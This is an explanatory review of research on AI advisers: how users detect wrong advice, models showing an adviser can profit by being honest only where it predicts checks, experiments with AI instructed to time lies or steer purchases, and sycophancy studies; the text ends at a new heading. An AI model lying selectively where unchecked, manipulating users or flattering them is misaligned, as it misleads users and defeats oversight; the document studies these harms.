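Even if the truth advantage is real, it would help only some of the time. Participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence. People also tend to ask for advice about things they don't know, and the experiments found almost no advantage in those cases.

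### Mistaken or working against you

People can learn from feedback that an adviser was wrong, but not why. At the end of the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for incorrect answers. For the adviser that was always wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, so participants considered both explanations likely, and about equally so.

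Participants could not easily tell the two apart from the evidence they had. On two questions, the adviser that was always wrong gave the same wrong answer as the participant, which looks like an ordinary error. On the other two, it defended a wrong answer with plausible reasons, much as a person with a common misconception would.

The reason for an adviser's errors affects what the user should do next. A user who realises that the adviser is always wrong can do well by choosing the other option, but one who thinks the errors were accidental has no reason to expect the next answer to be wrong and can only give the advice less weight.

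How quickly a user should conclude that an adviser is always wrong depends on how often they expect an ordinary adviser to be right. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that an adviser is always wrong, and otherwise expects it to be right 80% of the time, with each answer independent of the rest. An ordinary adviser would give four wrong answers in a row with a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, so four errors in a row should raise the user's estimate of the chance that the adviser is always wrong from 1% to 86%. If the questions are so hard that an ordinary adviser would be right only half the time, the same four errors should raise it to just 14%.

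Participants in these experiments had good reason to think the questions were hard, so it was defensible to treat the adviser as merely unreliable. Doing the opposite of what it said would have worked every time in the third experiment, but it would not have helped with the last question in the first experiment, because the adviser's answer to that question was right for about half of the participants whatever its record.

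The results can't show whether anyone deliberately did the opposite of what the adviser said. In the last conversation it always disagreed with the participant, so someone who did the opposite and someone who ignored it would both have kept their first answer. To tell them apart, researchers would need an always-wrong adviser that agrees with the participant. Only someone who had worked out that it was always wrong would then switch to the other option.

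### What makes a false answer convincing

Jones and colleagues had a language model label all 3,563 conversations to find tactics that predicted success. The odds that an AI adviser would persuade someone who disagreed with it were 1.55 times as high in conversations that contained flattery. This could be because advisers compliment people who are already changing their minds. To reduce that possibility, the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message and controlled for what the participant had said first. Flattery was the only tactic that still predicted success, with an odds ratio of 2.49.

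This is still a correlation, because nobody assigned flattery at random. Flattery also can't be essential to persuasion, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) assigned an AI adviser's style at random and found that, in most exam subjects, people trusted explanations with a neutral tone more than flattering or emotional ones. The 205 participants read the AI's answers to 40 questions, 10 right and 30 wrong, each with a short explanation, and rated their trust in each one from 1 to 7. Wrong answers were most convincing when the explanation resembled the writing of an expert in the field.

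Both findings may be right. A compliment from someone replying to you can feel like a response to what you said, while one attached to a written explanation may look like salesmanship. The studies also measured different things. Fan and colleagues recorded how much people trusted an answer, not whether they adopted it.

Their main claim is that people trust wrong answers almost as much as right ones if the explanation is persuasive. The averages behind it, 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, come only from the roughly 65% of cases in which participants said they based their rating mainly on the explanation. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Participants gave their reason after seeing the answer, so someone who spotted an error would naturally say they had used their own knowledge. The explanation-based cases therefore leave out many of the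 errors that participants caught. Across all cases, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones.

The results by difficulty are more informative, because difficulty doesn't depend on what participants said afterwards. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers 0.20 points more than right ones. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments, where false answers lost influence only among people who felt sure of their own answers.

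An explanation can also add to the effect of a false verdict, as Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. In their experiment, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on each, which was sometimes wrong, and could then revise their rating. In half of the design, participants saw only the verdict. In the other half, they also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a language model much older than current ones.

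Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so people were responding mostly to the verdict. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, however, arguments mattered more than the recommendation alone, perhaps because the adviser could reply to objections or because participants began with a firm answer.

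Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that deceptive explanations are more convincing. If people's first ratings already lean towards the truth, an honest explanation can move them only a little further, while a deceptive one can move them across most of the scale.

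Deceptive explanations were sometimes less persuasive when their logic was faulty. The researchers checked whether each explanation, if true, would establish the verdict. When it would not, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower. They found no significant effect for true headlines, so faulty logic did not seem to protect people from being talked out of something true.

Feeling knowledgeable offered little protection in either study. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject got more of its questions right at first but were no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted persuasion somewhat better. Danry and colleagues found that people who claimed more knowledge of a topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines that came with a deceptive explanation.

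Repeated wrong answers didn't reduce trust much either. Three-quarters of the answers in the study by Fan and colleagues were wrong, and the procedure they describe includes no feedback. Trust fell by about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over all 40. People's trust in an answer didn't measurably depend on whether the previous one was right.

Trust was much lower after a run of answers that a participant had distrusted, falling to about 2 after ten in a row. Fan and colleagues interpret this to mean that people lose trust as they detect more errors. But they counted any low rating of a wrong answer as a detection, and someone who has just given ten low ratings probably gives low ratings in general. To show that catching errors makes people more wary, researchers would have to compare each participant's later ratings with their earlier ones.

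## When does seeking reliance lead an adviser to tell the truth?

An adviser that wants its user to come back has a reason to be honest, because a user who catches an error may stop asking. The strength of this reason depends on how often users discover errors and how much the adviser values future consultations.

### An adviser with a future

In the earlier example, a user who would answer 60% of questions correctly alone gave the same final answer as an honest adviser 84% of the time, and as an always-agreeing adviser every time. Suppose this user now returns with a new question each round. The adviser earns a point whenever the user's final answer matches its own. The user discovers each wrong answer with probability *q* (not the *q* in the earlier formula) and leaves for good after discovering one. A point in the next round is worth *d* points now, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

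The honest adviser is never wrong in this example, so it never loses the user. It earns 0.84 points a round on average, and the total is worth

0.84 / (1 − *d*).

The agreeing adviser earns a full point each round, but it endorses a wrong answer 40% of the time. The user therefore leaves with probability 0.4*q* after each round, and the adviser's total is worth

1 / (1 − *d*(1 − 0.4*q*)).

Honesty pays when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

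*q* > 0.476 (1 − *d*) / *d*.

We can derive the same condition from a single question that the user has wrong. Agreeing earns 1 point now and correcting the user earns 0.6 on average, so agreeing earns 0.4 more. But agreeing also carries a probability *q* of losing all future points, which are worth *d* × 0.84 / (1 − *d*) to an honest adviser. Correcting the user is therefore better when *q* × *d* × 0.84 / (1 − *d*) is greater than 0.4. Dividing both sides by 0.84 gives the 0.476.

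For *d* = 0.9, honesty benefits the adviser if more than about 5% of errors are discovered. For *d* = 0.5, the threshold is 48%. If the adviser discounts the future only because the user might stop consulting it for unrelated reasons, *d* = 0.9 corresponds to an average of ten consultations and *d* = 0.5 to an average of two. Below *d* = 0.32, honesty doesn't benefit the adviser even if every error is discovered.

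For an AI system, *d* depends on what its training rewards, which may not match what its developer wants. If a company trains its model only on ratings of single conversations, the model gains nothing in training when a user comes back, so its *d* is effectively zero even if the company hopes to keep subscribers for years.

### What the condition assumes

The most important assumption is that users leave when they see an error. If only half do, the share of errors that must be discovered doubles, to about 11% for *d* = 0.9 and 95% for *d* = 0.5. Real users may well be this forgiving. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, many participants still followed their adviser after learning of four errors, though they couldn't dismiss it.

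The example also favors honesty because the honest adviser is never wrong. If the honest adviser is right 90% of the time, its mistakes drive users away too. If the user otherwise behaves as before, the share of errors that must come to light rises to about 8% for *d* = 0.9 and 72% for *d* = 0.5.

Some users may leave because an adviser disagrees with them. An honest adviser disagrees on 40% of the questions, which is also how often an agreeing adviser is wrong. If users are as likely to leave after a disagreement as after a wrong answer, both advisers keep their users equally long. The agreeing adviser earns more in every round, so it always earns more in total.

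Losing a user must also harm the adviser. An adviser that can immediately replace anyone who leaves has no reason to be careful, but one whose errors become public may lose many users over a single mistake.

### Answers that will be checked

We have assumed so far that the adviser does not know which errors users will discover. In practice, it may be able to predict this. A user will soon find out whether a piece of code runs, but may never find out whether they were right to turn down a job.

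Suppose the user will check a random share *q* of the answers, and the adviser knows which ones. If the user is wrong on a question they won't check, agreeing earns the adviser a full point at no risk. If they are wrong on one they will check, agreeing earns 0.4 points more than honesty but is certain to lose the user. The adviser does best to be honest on the checked questions and agree on all the others, if it values the future enough (*d* above about 0.3).

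This adviser never loses the user and earns an average of 0.84*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.16*q* points a round. The table compares it with the other two advisers when the user checks one answer in ten.

| Adviser | Value to the adviser, *d* = 0.9 | Value to the adviser, *d* = 0.5 | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 8.40 | 1.68 | 84% |
| Always agrees | 7.35 | 1.92 | 60% |
| Honest only where checked | 9.84 | 1.97 | 62% |

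The selective adviser does best in both columns, while its user is barely more accurate than someone with no adviser. The user can't discover this from experience, because every answer they check turns out to be correct. As they come to trust this record, they have less reason to check other answers.

A user with *d* = 0.9 who checks one answer in ten at random, without the adviser knowing which, would make honesty the adviser's better strategy on every question. If the adviser can predict the checks, the same amount of checking makes it honest on only a tenth of the questions. If the chance of a check varies from question to question, an adviser with *d* = 0.9 should be honest wherever that chance is above roughly 5%.

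Human advisers also become more agreeable when they know what a client thinks and nobody will check the advice. Luo, Zhang and Pan (2025), in *Do we advise as one likes?*, asked participants to advise a client on whether the prices shown for properties were too high or too low, and how much to bet. Participants advised first without knowing the client's opinion, then again on the same properties after seeing it. The researchers had programmed the fictitious client to disagree with half of each participant's original judgements. Participants knew that neither they nor the client would learn which judgements were correct.

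In the first study, with 73 participants, the researchers told advisers that the client's rating would determine their bonus. Advisers often moved towards the client's opinion, even when it was wrong. When the client was wrong, the odds that advisers would change their judgement were about 3.9 times as high when they had first disagreed with the client, and so been right, as when they had agreed. In a second study, with 62 participants, the bonus depended on the accuracy of the advice, and this ratio fell to about 2.3. Paying for accuracy seems to have reduced the effect without removing it.

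Some of this may have been reasonable, since a client's opinion can contain information, and advisers moved more readily towards correct opinions than wrong ones. But the second study also included a round in which advisers no longer saw any opinion and advised either the same client or a new one. Those with a new client were less likely to keep the changes they had made. If they had only been learning from the first client's opinions, a change of client should have made no difference.

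In two later studies, Luo and colleagues showed advisers after each piece of advice whether the client had accepted it, which did not indicate whether the advice was right. Some clients at times preferred advice that contradicted their own opinion, and advisers learned to agree or disagree according to what the client was accepting. A model in which advisers learned from acceptance and rejection fitted their behaviour best.

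### Building credibility and spending it

The user in the repeated example follows a fixed rule without considering the adviser's motives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who is uncertain about those motives and has to judge them from the adviser's behaviour. An adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. This gives even a disloyal adviser a reason to behave well for a while, and the theory describes when it benefits from exploiting its reputation.

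Suppose a disloyal adviser gains whatever its user loses, and the user asks first about a £10 decision and later about a £1,000 one. If the user discovered a lie about the first decision, the adviser would lose its chance to gain from the second. Its best strategy is therefore to tell the truth the first time and lie the second.

The user can allow for this when judging the adviser's record. Suppose they think the adviser is 80% likely to be loyal, that a loyal adviser always tells the truth, and that a disloyal one would lie half the time at this stage. A true answer then raises their estimate of loyalty to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 89%. But if a disloyal adviser would always tell the truth about small decisions, true answers about them are no evidence of loyalty, however many the adviser gives, and the estimate should stay at 80%.

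In 1992, Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended Sobel's model to advisers whose information is sometimes wrong. This makes a disloyal adviser somewhat harder to detect, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. In both versions, the disloyal adviser sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), advisers in this research usually build trust early and then exploit it, which destroys the trust.

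Unlike Sobel's disloyal adviser, a reliance-seeking adviser has no reason to wait for one large betrayal. It gains a little each time it leaves a mistaken user uncorrected, whether the decision is large or small, unless the size of the decision affects how likely the user is to check. Like the disloyal adviser, though, it has nothing left to protect once it expects the user to leave anyway.

### Choosing when to mislead

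*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI adviser that could choose when to lie. It aimed to lower the users' score, so it resembles Sobel's disloyal adviser more than one that seeks reliance. Users' trust helped it only because its lies did more damage when people believed it.

Twenty-five teams of three university students played 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, the team chose a difficulty level and each student answered the question alone. The students then saw the AI's answer, discussed all the answers, and divided points among themselves and the AI according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. After each round, everyone learned the correct answer.

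For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. In each of the remaining 15, a planning program decided whether the AI would lie. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, if that student was wrong. If all three students were right, it gave the correct answer, and if all three were wrong, it gave a wrong one. Like the always-agreeing adviser, it therefore lied by agreeing with a student, and each lie could pass for a mistake that a good player had also made.

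#### The trust model

To plan its lies, the AI needed a forecast of how each one would affect trust. One version of it used a formula that the researchers adapted from work by Guo and Yang (2021) on one person and one machine. It treats trust as a number between 0 and 1, drawn from the distribution

Beta(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ, 1 + *w*_f*n*_f).

Here *n*ₛ and *n*_f are the numbers of successes and failures the person has seen, and the weights *w*ₛ and *w*_f measure how strongly the person reacts to each. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has a mean of *a* / (*a* + *b*), so average trust starts at 0.5, rises with successes and falls with failures.

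A person who reacts twice as strongly to failures as to successes might have *w*ₛ = 1 and *w*_f = 2. After eight successes and two failures, the distribution is Beta(9, 5) and mean trust is 9/14, or 0.64. One more failure makes it Beta(9, 7), with a mean of 0.56. Three further successes raise the mean only to 0.63, so the adviser needs four to make up for that one failure.

A longer record makes each failure less damaging. After 80 successes and 20 failures, mean trust is 0.66, and another failure lowers it by only 0.01. The adviser still needs four successes to recover, but it loses little in the meantime.

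This person is much more forgiving than the user in the repeated example. An adviser that was wrong once in every five rounds could continue indefinitely, with mean trust settling near 0.67. If people behave like this, concern for the future makes an adviser lie less often but doesn't stop it altogether. The adviser can also choose the rounds where a lie will do the most damage.

The researchers used the first ten rounds to estimate separate weights for trust in people and trust in the AI, then scaled the results so that each student's trust in the four players added up to 1. The AI used this model to plan its lies by simulating the rest of the game. The second version of the AI instead used a small neural network trained on data from earlier teams, and it planned five rounds ahead.

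#### What happened to the teams

Teams scored lower under both versions than expected from their first ten rounds. The loss was statistically significant for the 13 teams facing the neural-network version (*p* < 0.01) but not for the 12 facing the formula-based one (*p* = 0.12). The difference between the versions was significant (*p* < 0.05). Musaffar and colleagues plot the losses but do not give exact figures.

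Teams gave the AI's chosen answer fewer points as the rounds went on, clearly under the neural-network version (*p* < 0.001 for the downward slope) and only weakly under the other. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people do learn to distrust an unreliable AI, but only after it has done significant harm. The harm occurred even though the students saw the correct answer after every round.

Distrusting the AI didn't help the teams identify their best player. The share of points they gave to the most accurate student's answers didn't clearly rise, nor did the share they gave to the least accurate student's clearly fall. This is possibly because the AI's lies always supported the most accurate student when that student was wrong, which may have led the teams to trust both of them less. The researchers also suggest a simpler explanation, that the students were too similar in ability for anyone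 to tell them apart quickly.

The formula predicted how the students allocated their points less accurately than the assumption that they would give everyone an equal share, and the neural network did best. The researchers suspect that an error on an easy question reduces trust in an AI more than an error on a hard one, which a simple count of failures can't capture. Teams also gave the AI fewer points on easy questions than on hard ones. An adviser could therefore mislead them with the least loss of trust on hard questions, where they relied on it most and were least likely to notice.

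The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the timing of the lies, because it had no third set of teams whose AI told the same number of lies at random. It also had no teams whose AI stayed 75% accurate for all 25 rounds, so tiredness or some other change over the session could have lowered the later scores. Harder questions are an unlikely explanation, because hard ones made up 47% of the tabulated questions in the first ten rounds and 49% in the last 15.

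Musaffar and colleagues then gave the same records to four language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and had them divide the points. The models saw the current answers, the students' chat and who had been right in each earlier round, but not the questions. The researchers also warned them that one or more teammates might be giving wrong answers on purpose. Despite the warning and the complete record of who had been right, all four scored significantly less during the attack. The two that reasoned before answering lost the most, though mainly because they had been doing better before it.

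### When reputation distorts honest advice

Concern for the future can also make a well-meaning adviser lie. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the user wants, but whom the user suspects of bias. As in the Crawford–Sobel model, sending a message carries no direct penalty, and the user can't verify what it says.

In one of his examples, an investor decides how much to put into a risky asset. The financial adviser may mean well, or may want the investor to buy as much as possible to clear surplus stock. The adviser's information about whether the asset will do well is sometimes wrong. The investor hears the advice, invests, sees how the asset performs, and revises their opinion of the adviser. The adviser then advises them on a second investment.

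For example, suppose the asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser's information is right 75% of the time. The investor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is well meaning. Assume that the best share of the investor's money to invest equals the probability that the asset will do well, and that a well-meaning adviser always reports honestly. If a biased adviser cares equally about both investments, Morris's analysis implies that they will always say "buy".

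An investor who hears "don't buy" knows the advice is honest and invests 25%. An investor who hears "buy" invests 58%, but would invest 75% if they were sure the adviser was acting in good faith. A poor reputation therefore weakens an adviser's second-round advice, which is the only reason a well-meaning adviser in the model cares about reputation.

| First-round advice | How the asset performs | Investor's belief that the adviser is well meaning |
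|---|---|---|
| Don't buy | Well or badly | 100% |
| Buy | Well | 43% |
| Buy | Badly | 20% |

An adviser who honestly says "buy" loses reputation even when the asset does well, because a biased adviser would have said the same. Saying "don't buy" improves their reputation even when the advice is wrong. A well-meaning adviser who believes the asset will do well therefore has to choose between helping the investor now and having more influence next time.

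With these numbers, the adviser still does better by being honest unless the second investment matters to them about 12 times as much as the first. But the problem gets worse as the second decision becomes more important. If well-meaning advisers avoid saying "buy" to protect their reputation, anyone who does say it looks even more suspicious, so biased advisers avoid it too. Morris proves that when the second decision is important enough, which is when advisers have the most reason to show good faith, their first-round advice contains no information about either the investment or their motives.

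This total loss of information is certain only when the first decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the damage. The user can also benefit from keeping track of an adviser's reputation. A biased adviser may give less biased advice to protect that reputation, and the user may learn whom to trust for the second decision. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from the well-meaning adviser's distortions.

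The result depends on the user knowing which recommendation a bad adviser would favor. In Sobel's model, a bad adviser wants the user to do the opposite of what is best, so no recommendation is suspicious in itself, and a well-meaning adviser loses nothing by telling the truth. Reputation can also support honesty if the adviser's information is always correct, because the user can then treat any false statement as proof of bad faith. The same is true if the adviser can later prove what they knew.

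A user who suspects an AI adviser of flattery expects it to lean towards agreeing with them. Applied to this case, Morris's model implies that even an honest adviser would lose some credibility by saying "you're right". If it wanted the user to listen next time, it might then have a reason to criticise a sound plan. The model doesn't show that real users think this way, and an adviser could avoid the problem by giving reasons the user can check.

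### Competing to be consulted

An adviser that wants repeat users often has rivals. Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, studied how people in this position adjust the confidence they express. Two advisers competed to guide a client looking for a coin hidden in a black or white urn. At the start of each round, the client chose which adviser to follow. Both advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The proportion of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser named an urn and stated their confidence on a scale of 1 to 5. The client opened the urn the chosen adviser recommended, and everyone saw what was inside.

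Earlier theories made opposite predictions about how an adviser responds to being ignored. According to a mathematical analysis by Bayarri and DeGroot, an ignored adviser should exaggerate, since they need a striking success to win the client back, while a chosen adviser should be cautious to protect their lead. Social rank theory instead predicts that people who are passed over will become more timid.

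In the main experiments, participants played one adviser and a computer controlled the client and the rival. The researchers tested 58 people online, 29 in a laboratory and 32 in a brain scanner. On average, participants claimed more confidence than the evidence justified, and they exaggerated more when the client had ignored them than when the client had chosen them (*p* = 0.002). The effect was small, at 0.28 standard deviations. They exaggerated most when the client ignored them even though they had recently done better than their rival.

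About a third of participants followed the timid pattern instead, becoming more confident when chosen. People who reported a greater fear of others' disapproval were more likely to follow it, though the correlation was weak (0.25). When 16 groups of three people played all the roles, advisers again exaggerated most when they were ignored despite having a better record. A later study, *Blend in or stand out*, replicated the main results online and linked people's choice of strategy to their level of social anxiety.

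Only the online participants earned more when the client chose them. The others received fixed pay, so money can't be the only reason they adjusted their advice. But their behaviour doesn't show that an AI system with the same goal would act similarly, because people may also exaggerate out of wounded pride.

Exaggeration can be worthwhile even though the outcome is visible in every round. To estimate how participants compared themselves with their rival, Hertz and colleagues added an adviser's stated confidence to their score when the advice was right and subtracted it when it was wrong. Suppose the evidence favours black by 60% to 40%. Recommending black earns 0.2 points on average with a confidence of 1, and 1 point with a confidence of 5. If a client judged advisers in this way, an adviser who always claimed to be certain would score higher on average. Their score would also vary more,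 which helps an adviser who is already behind.

A client would have to compare many claims with their outcomes to detect exaggerated confidence. If an adviser claims to be 90% sure when the evidence supports only 60%, it will still be right 60% of the time. Each correct answer will seem to support the claim, because a correct answer is 1.5 times as likely when the true probability is 90% as when it is 60%. A client who leaves after seeing one wrong answer can therefore deter false answers more easily than exaggerated confidence.

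## What happens in advice about money, purchases and personal life?

Advice about which fund to buy or whether to apologise to a friend is harder to score than a quiz answer, because people want different things and may never learn how the alternative would have turned out. Some researchers have designed financial decisions in which one option is better for everyone in the same position. Others record how advice changes people's choices, opinions or plans, which doesn't show whether the change helped them.

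### A choice between two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built an investment decision whose correct answer doesn't depend on luck or on how much risk a person likes. Participants received 100 units of play money, worth 25 pence, in each of six periods. They first decided how many units to put into an index fund each period, and the rest went into a savings account. Then they chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

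The final value of the investment is proportional to 0.91(*x* − 2) with A and to 0.97(*x* − 6) with B. Movements in the index multiply both by the same factor, so they can't change which is larger. A is better for anyone who invested less than 66.7 units, and B for anyone who invested more. Someone who invested 40 units ends up with about 5% more in the fund with A, and someone who invested all 100 ends up with about 2% more with B.

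The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, received the fees, the investor's *x* and an instruction to promote one provider, which the researchers picked at random. When they instead asked the model which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time, so it could usually have worked out when it was promoting the worse one. The researchers presented the chatbot neutrally to some investors. They told others that it came from their bank, played by another participant, whose bonus would depend on which provider the investor chose. They didn't say which choice would earn the bonus. A third group talked to human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they had to promote.

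Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. This table shows how many did so after advice.

| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

One line of its instructions determined whether the chatbot prevented many mistakes or caused many. Knowing that the bank had a financial interest did not make investors any harder to steer. The professionals were nearly as effective as the chatbot at steering investors to the worse provider, but only 200 investors spoke to a professional, so that comparison is imprecise.

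Chatbot advice also misled people who tended to choose well on their own. Among those who had invested at least 67 units, 87.7% picked the better provider without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the other one. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy is enough protection. But many in this group may have chosen correctly just by looking for the lower management fee. That habit would also explain why only 28.1% of those who had invested less chose correctly without advice, since it would have led them to the wrong provider. People who reach the right answer by a rule of thumb may be easier to talk out of it than people who have done the calculation.

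Choosing the wrong provider also cost investors little. At average returns, an investor who put in all 100 units lost about 6 pence. Investors most often sent only one message, and people might ask more questions about their actual savings. But a 2% difference would be just as hard to spot in a real pension, where it could cost thousands of pounds.

### Hidden aims in shopping and personal problems

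*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of decisions, but the researchers had to judge for themselves which options were harmful. The 233 participants each read three short scenarios and played the person asking for advice. Some scenarios were about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine, an online clothes shop) and others were about personal problems (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend, criticism at work). Participants rated four options, discussed them with an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

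Each scenario had one best option. In the purchase scenarios, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, one that exceeded the person's needs and budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that would cost more in the end. For the personal problems, the best option was to take practical steps and seek support, and the harmful ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

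All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and received the participant's personality scores. The neutral adviser was instructed to serve the user. The manipulative one had a harmful option to promote, and its prompt awarded it 100 points if the user came to favour that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. It was therefore a steering adviser that was also rewarded for the user's other harmful choices. A third adviser had the same scoring and a list of established tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

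| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral adviser and 62.3% with the manipulative one, but the effect is large either way. The tactics did not increase the effect. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues found that telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics did not make it more persuasive.

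More than a quarter of the people who discussed purchases with the neutral adviser also moved to a harmful option. Everyone in the experiment had an adviser, so the results can't show whether this came from the model's mistakes or from people changing their minds for other reasons. The results do show what the hidden aim added to ordinary advice from the same model.

The word "harmful" is easier to defend for the purchases than for the personal problems. A product that costs more than the buyer wanted to spend fails by the buyer's own standard. For the personal problems, Sabour and colleagues ranked the ways of coping by their links with anxiety and depression in earlier research. That research describes people on average, and stepping back from a particular quarrel may still be wise. The scenarios were also fictional, so no participant had to live with the choice.

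In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants talked to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, then made a hypothetical choice between two products. The researchers avoided ranking the products. The assistant, which was instructed not to lie, asked about participants' preferences and subtly promoted one product. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had promoted the other one. Participants also rated the promoted product 19% more attractive.

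This is clear evidence of influence, but neither measure shows that anyone ended up with a less suitable product. Steering would harm customers only if it led them to pay more or to choose a product that suited them less well, and a shop has the most to gain from steering when customers would otherwise pass over the product it promotes.

### Did people notice?

In the experiment by Werner and colleagues, 61% of participants thought the assistant was trying to influence their choice. The steering still had a significant effect on them, though it worked better on the other 39%. Some people would probably suspect even a neutral shopping assistant, so the 61% may include guesses.

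A larger shopping experiment found much less suspicion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested five recent models with 2,012 participants. Only 22.3% of those who talked to a chatbot built to sell sponsored products reported any bias. The paper suggests that people may see a "Sponsored" label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments for the product.

Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the adviser had a hidden motive, but some mentioned one in their comments. For purchases, 13.2% did so after talking to the manipulative adviser and 28.9% after talking to the one with tactics. For personal problems, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. Comments miss people who had doubts but didn't write them down, while a direct question can make people suspicious who weren't before, so the true rate of suspicion probably lies between the rates from the two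 methods.

The tactics seem to have made the adviser more conspicuous without making it more effective. They also made it less popular. For purchases, 78.9% of participants found the adviser with tactics helpful, compared with 86.8% for the manipulative adviser without them and 97.5% for the neutral one. A company that wanted to steer its customers would therefore have little reason to give its chatbot such tactics.

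Users who notice that an assistant is steering them still don't know which option to choose. In the same way, a salesperson's enthusiasm for one of two products isn't evidence that either is better. The sensible response is to go back to one's own view of the two, but by then that view includes everything the assistant chose to mention. This may partly explain why people who noticed the steering still shifted toward the option the assistant favored.

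### Advisers that agree

A shopping assistant with a product to sell has to change some customers' minds, but an adviser can also get users to rely on it by endorsing what they already want to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, measured how often 11 language models did this and then tested how it affected people.

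The researchers gave the models 3,027 everyday requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where readers had decided that the poster did. They counted how many of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the user's action.

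The paper's main finding is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but it is unclear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. For everyday requests, the figure is 48% and people endorsed the action 39% of the time, so the models' rate would be about 58% if the figure is a relative increase and 87% if it is a difference in points. A difference in points is more likely, since a chart labels each model with its difference from the 39%. The models also endorsed 51% of the Reddit users whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 47% of the harmful acts.

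Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that Reddit may be an unfair comparison, because people there tend to be argumentative. However, Cheng and colleagues report similar results with other comparison groups, such as paid online workers. Maier's team made a fairer comparison by having people discuss a donation by live chat with either a chatbot or another participant. The chatbot affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations and the human advisers in 47%. Chatbots therefore do seem to agree more than people, although people advising strangers rarely disagreed openly either (3% of conversations, compared with 0% for the chatbot).

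Cheng and colleagues tested the consequences in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined behaving in a way that Reddit readers had condemned, for example in a dispute with someone they knew, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot that endorsed users' behaviour agreed with them about as often as leading commercial models do.

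People who received endorsement felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

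They nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the adviser somewhat more. In the first and third experiments, they were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Some described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

### When AI advice moves people away from their first leaning

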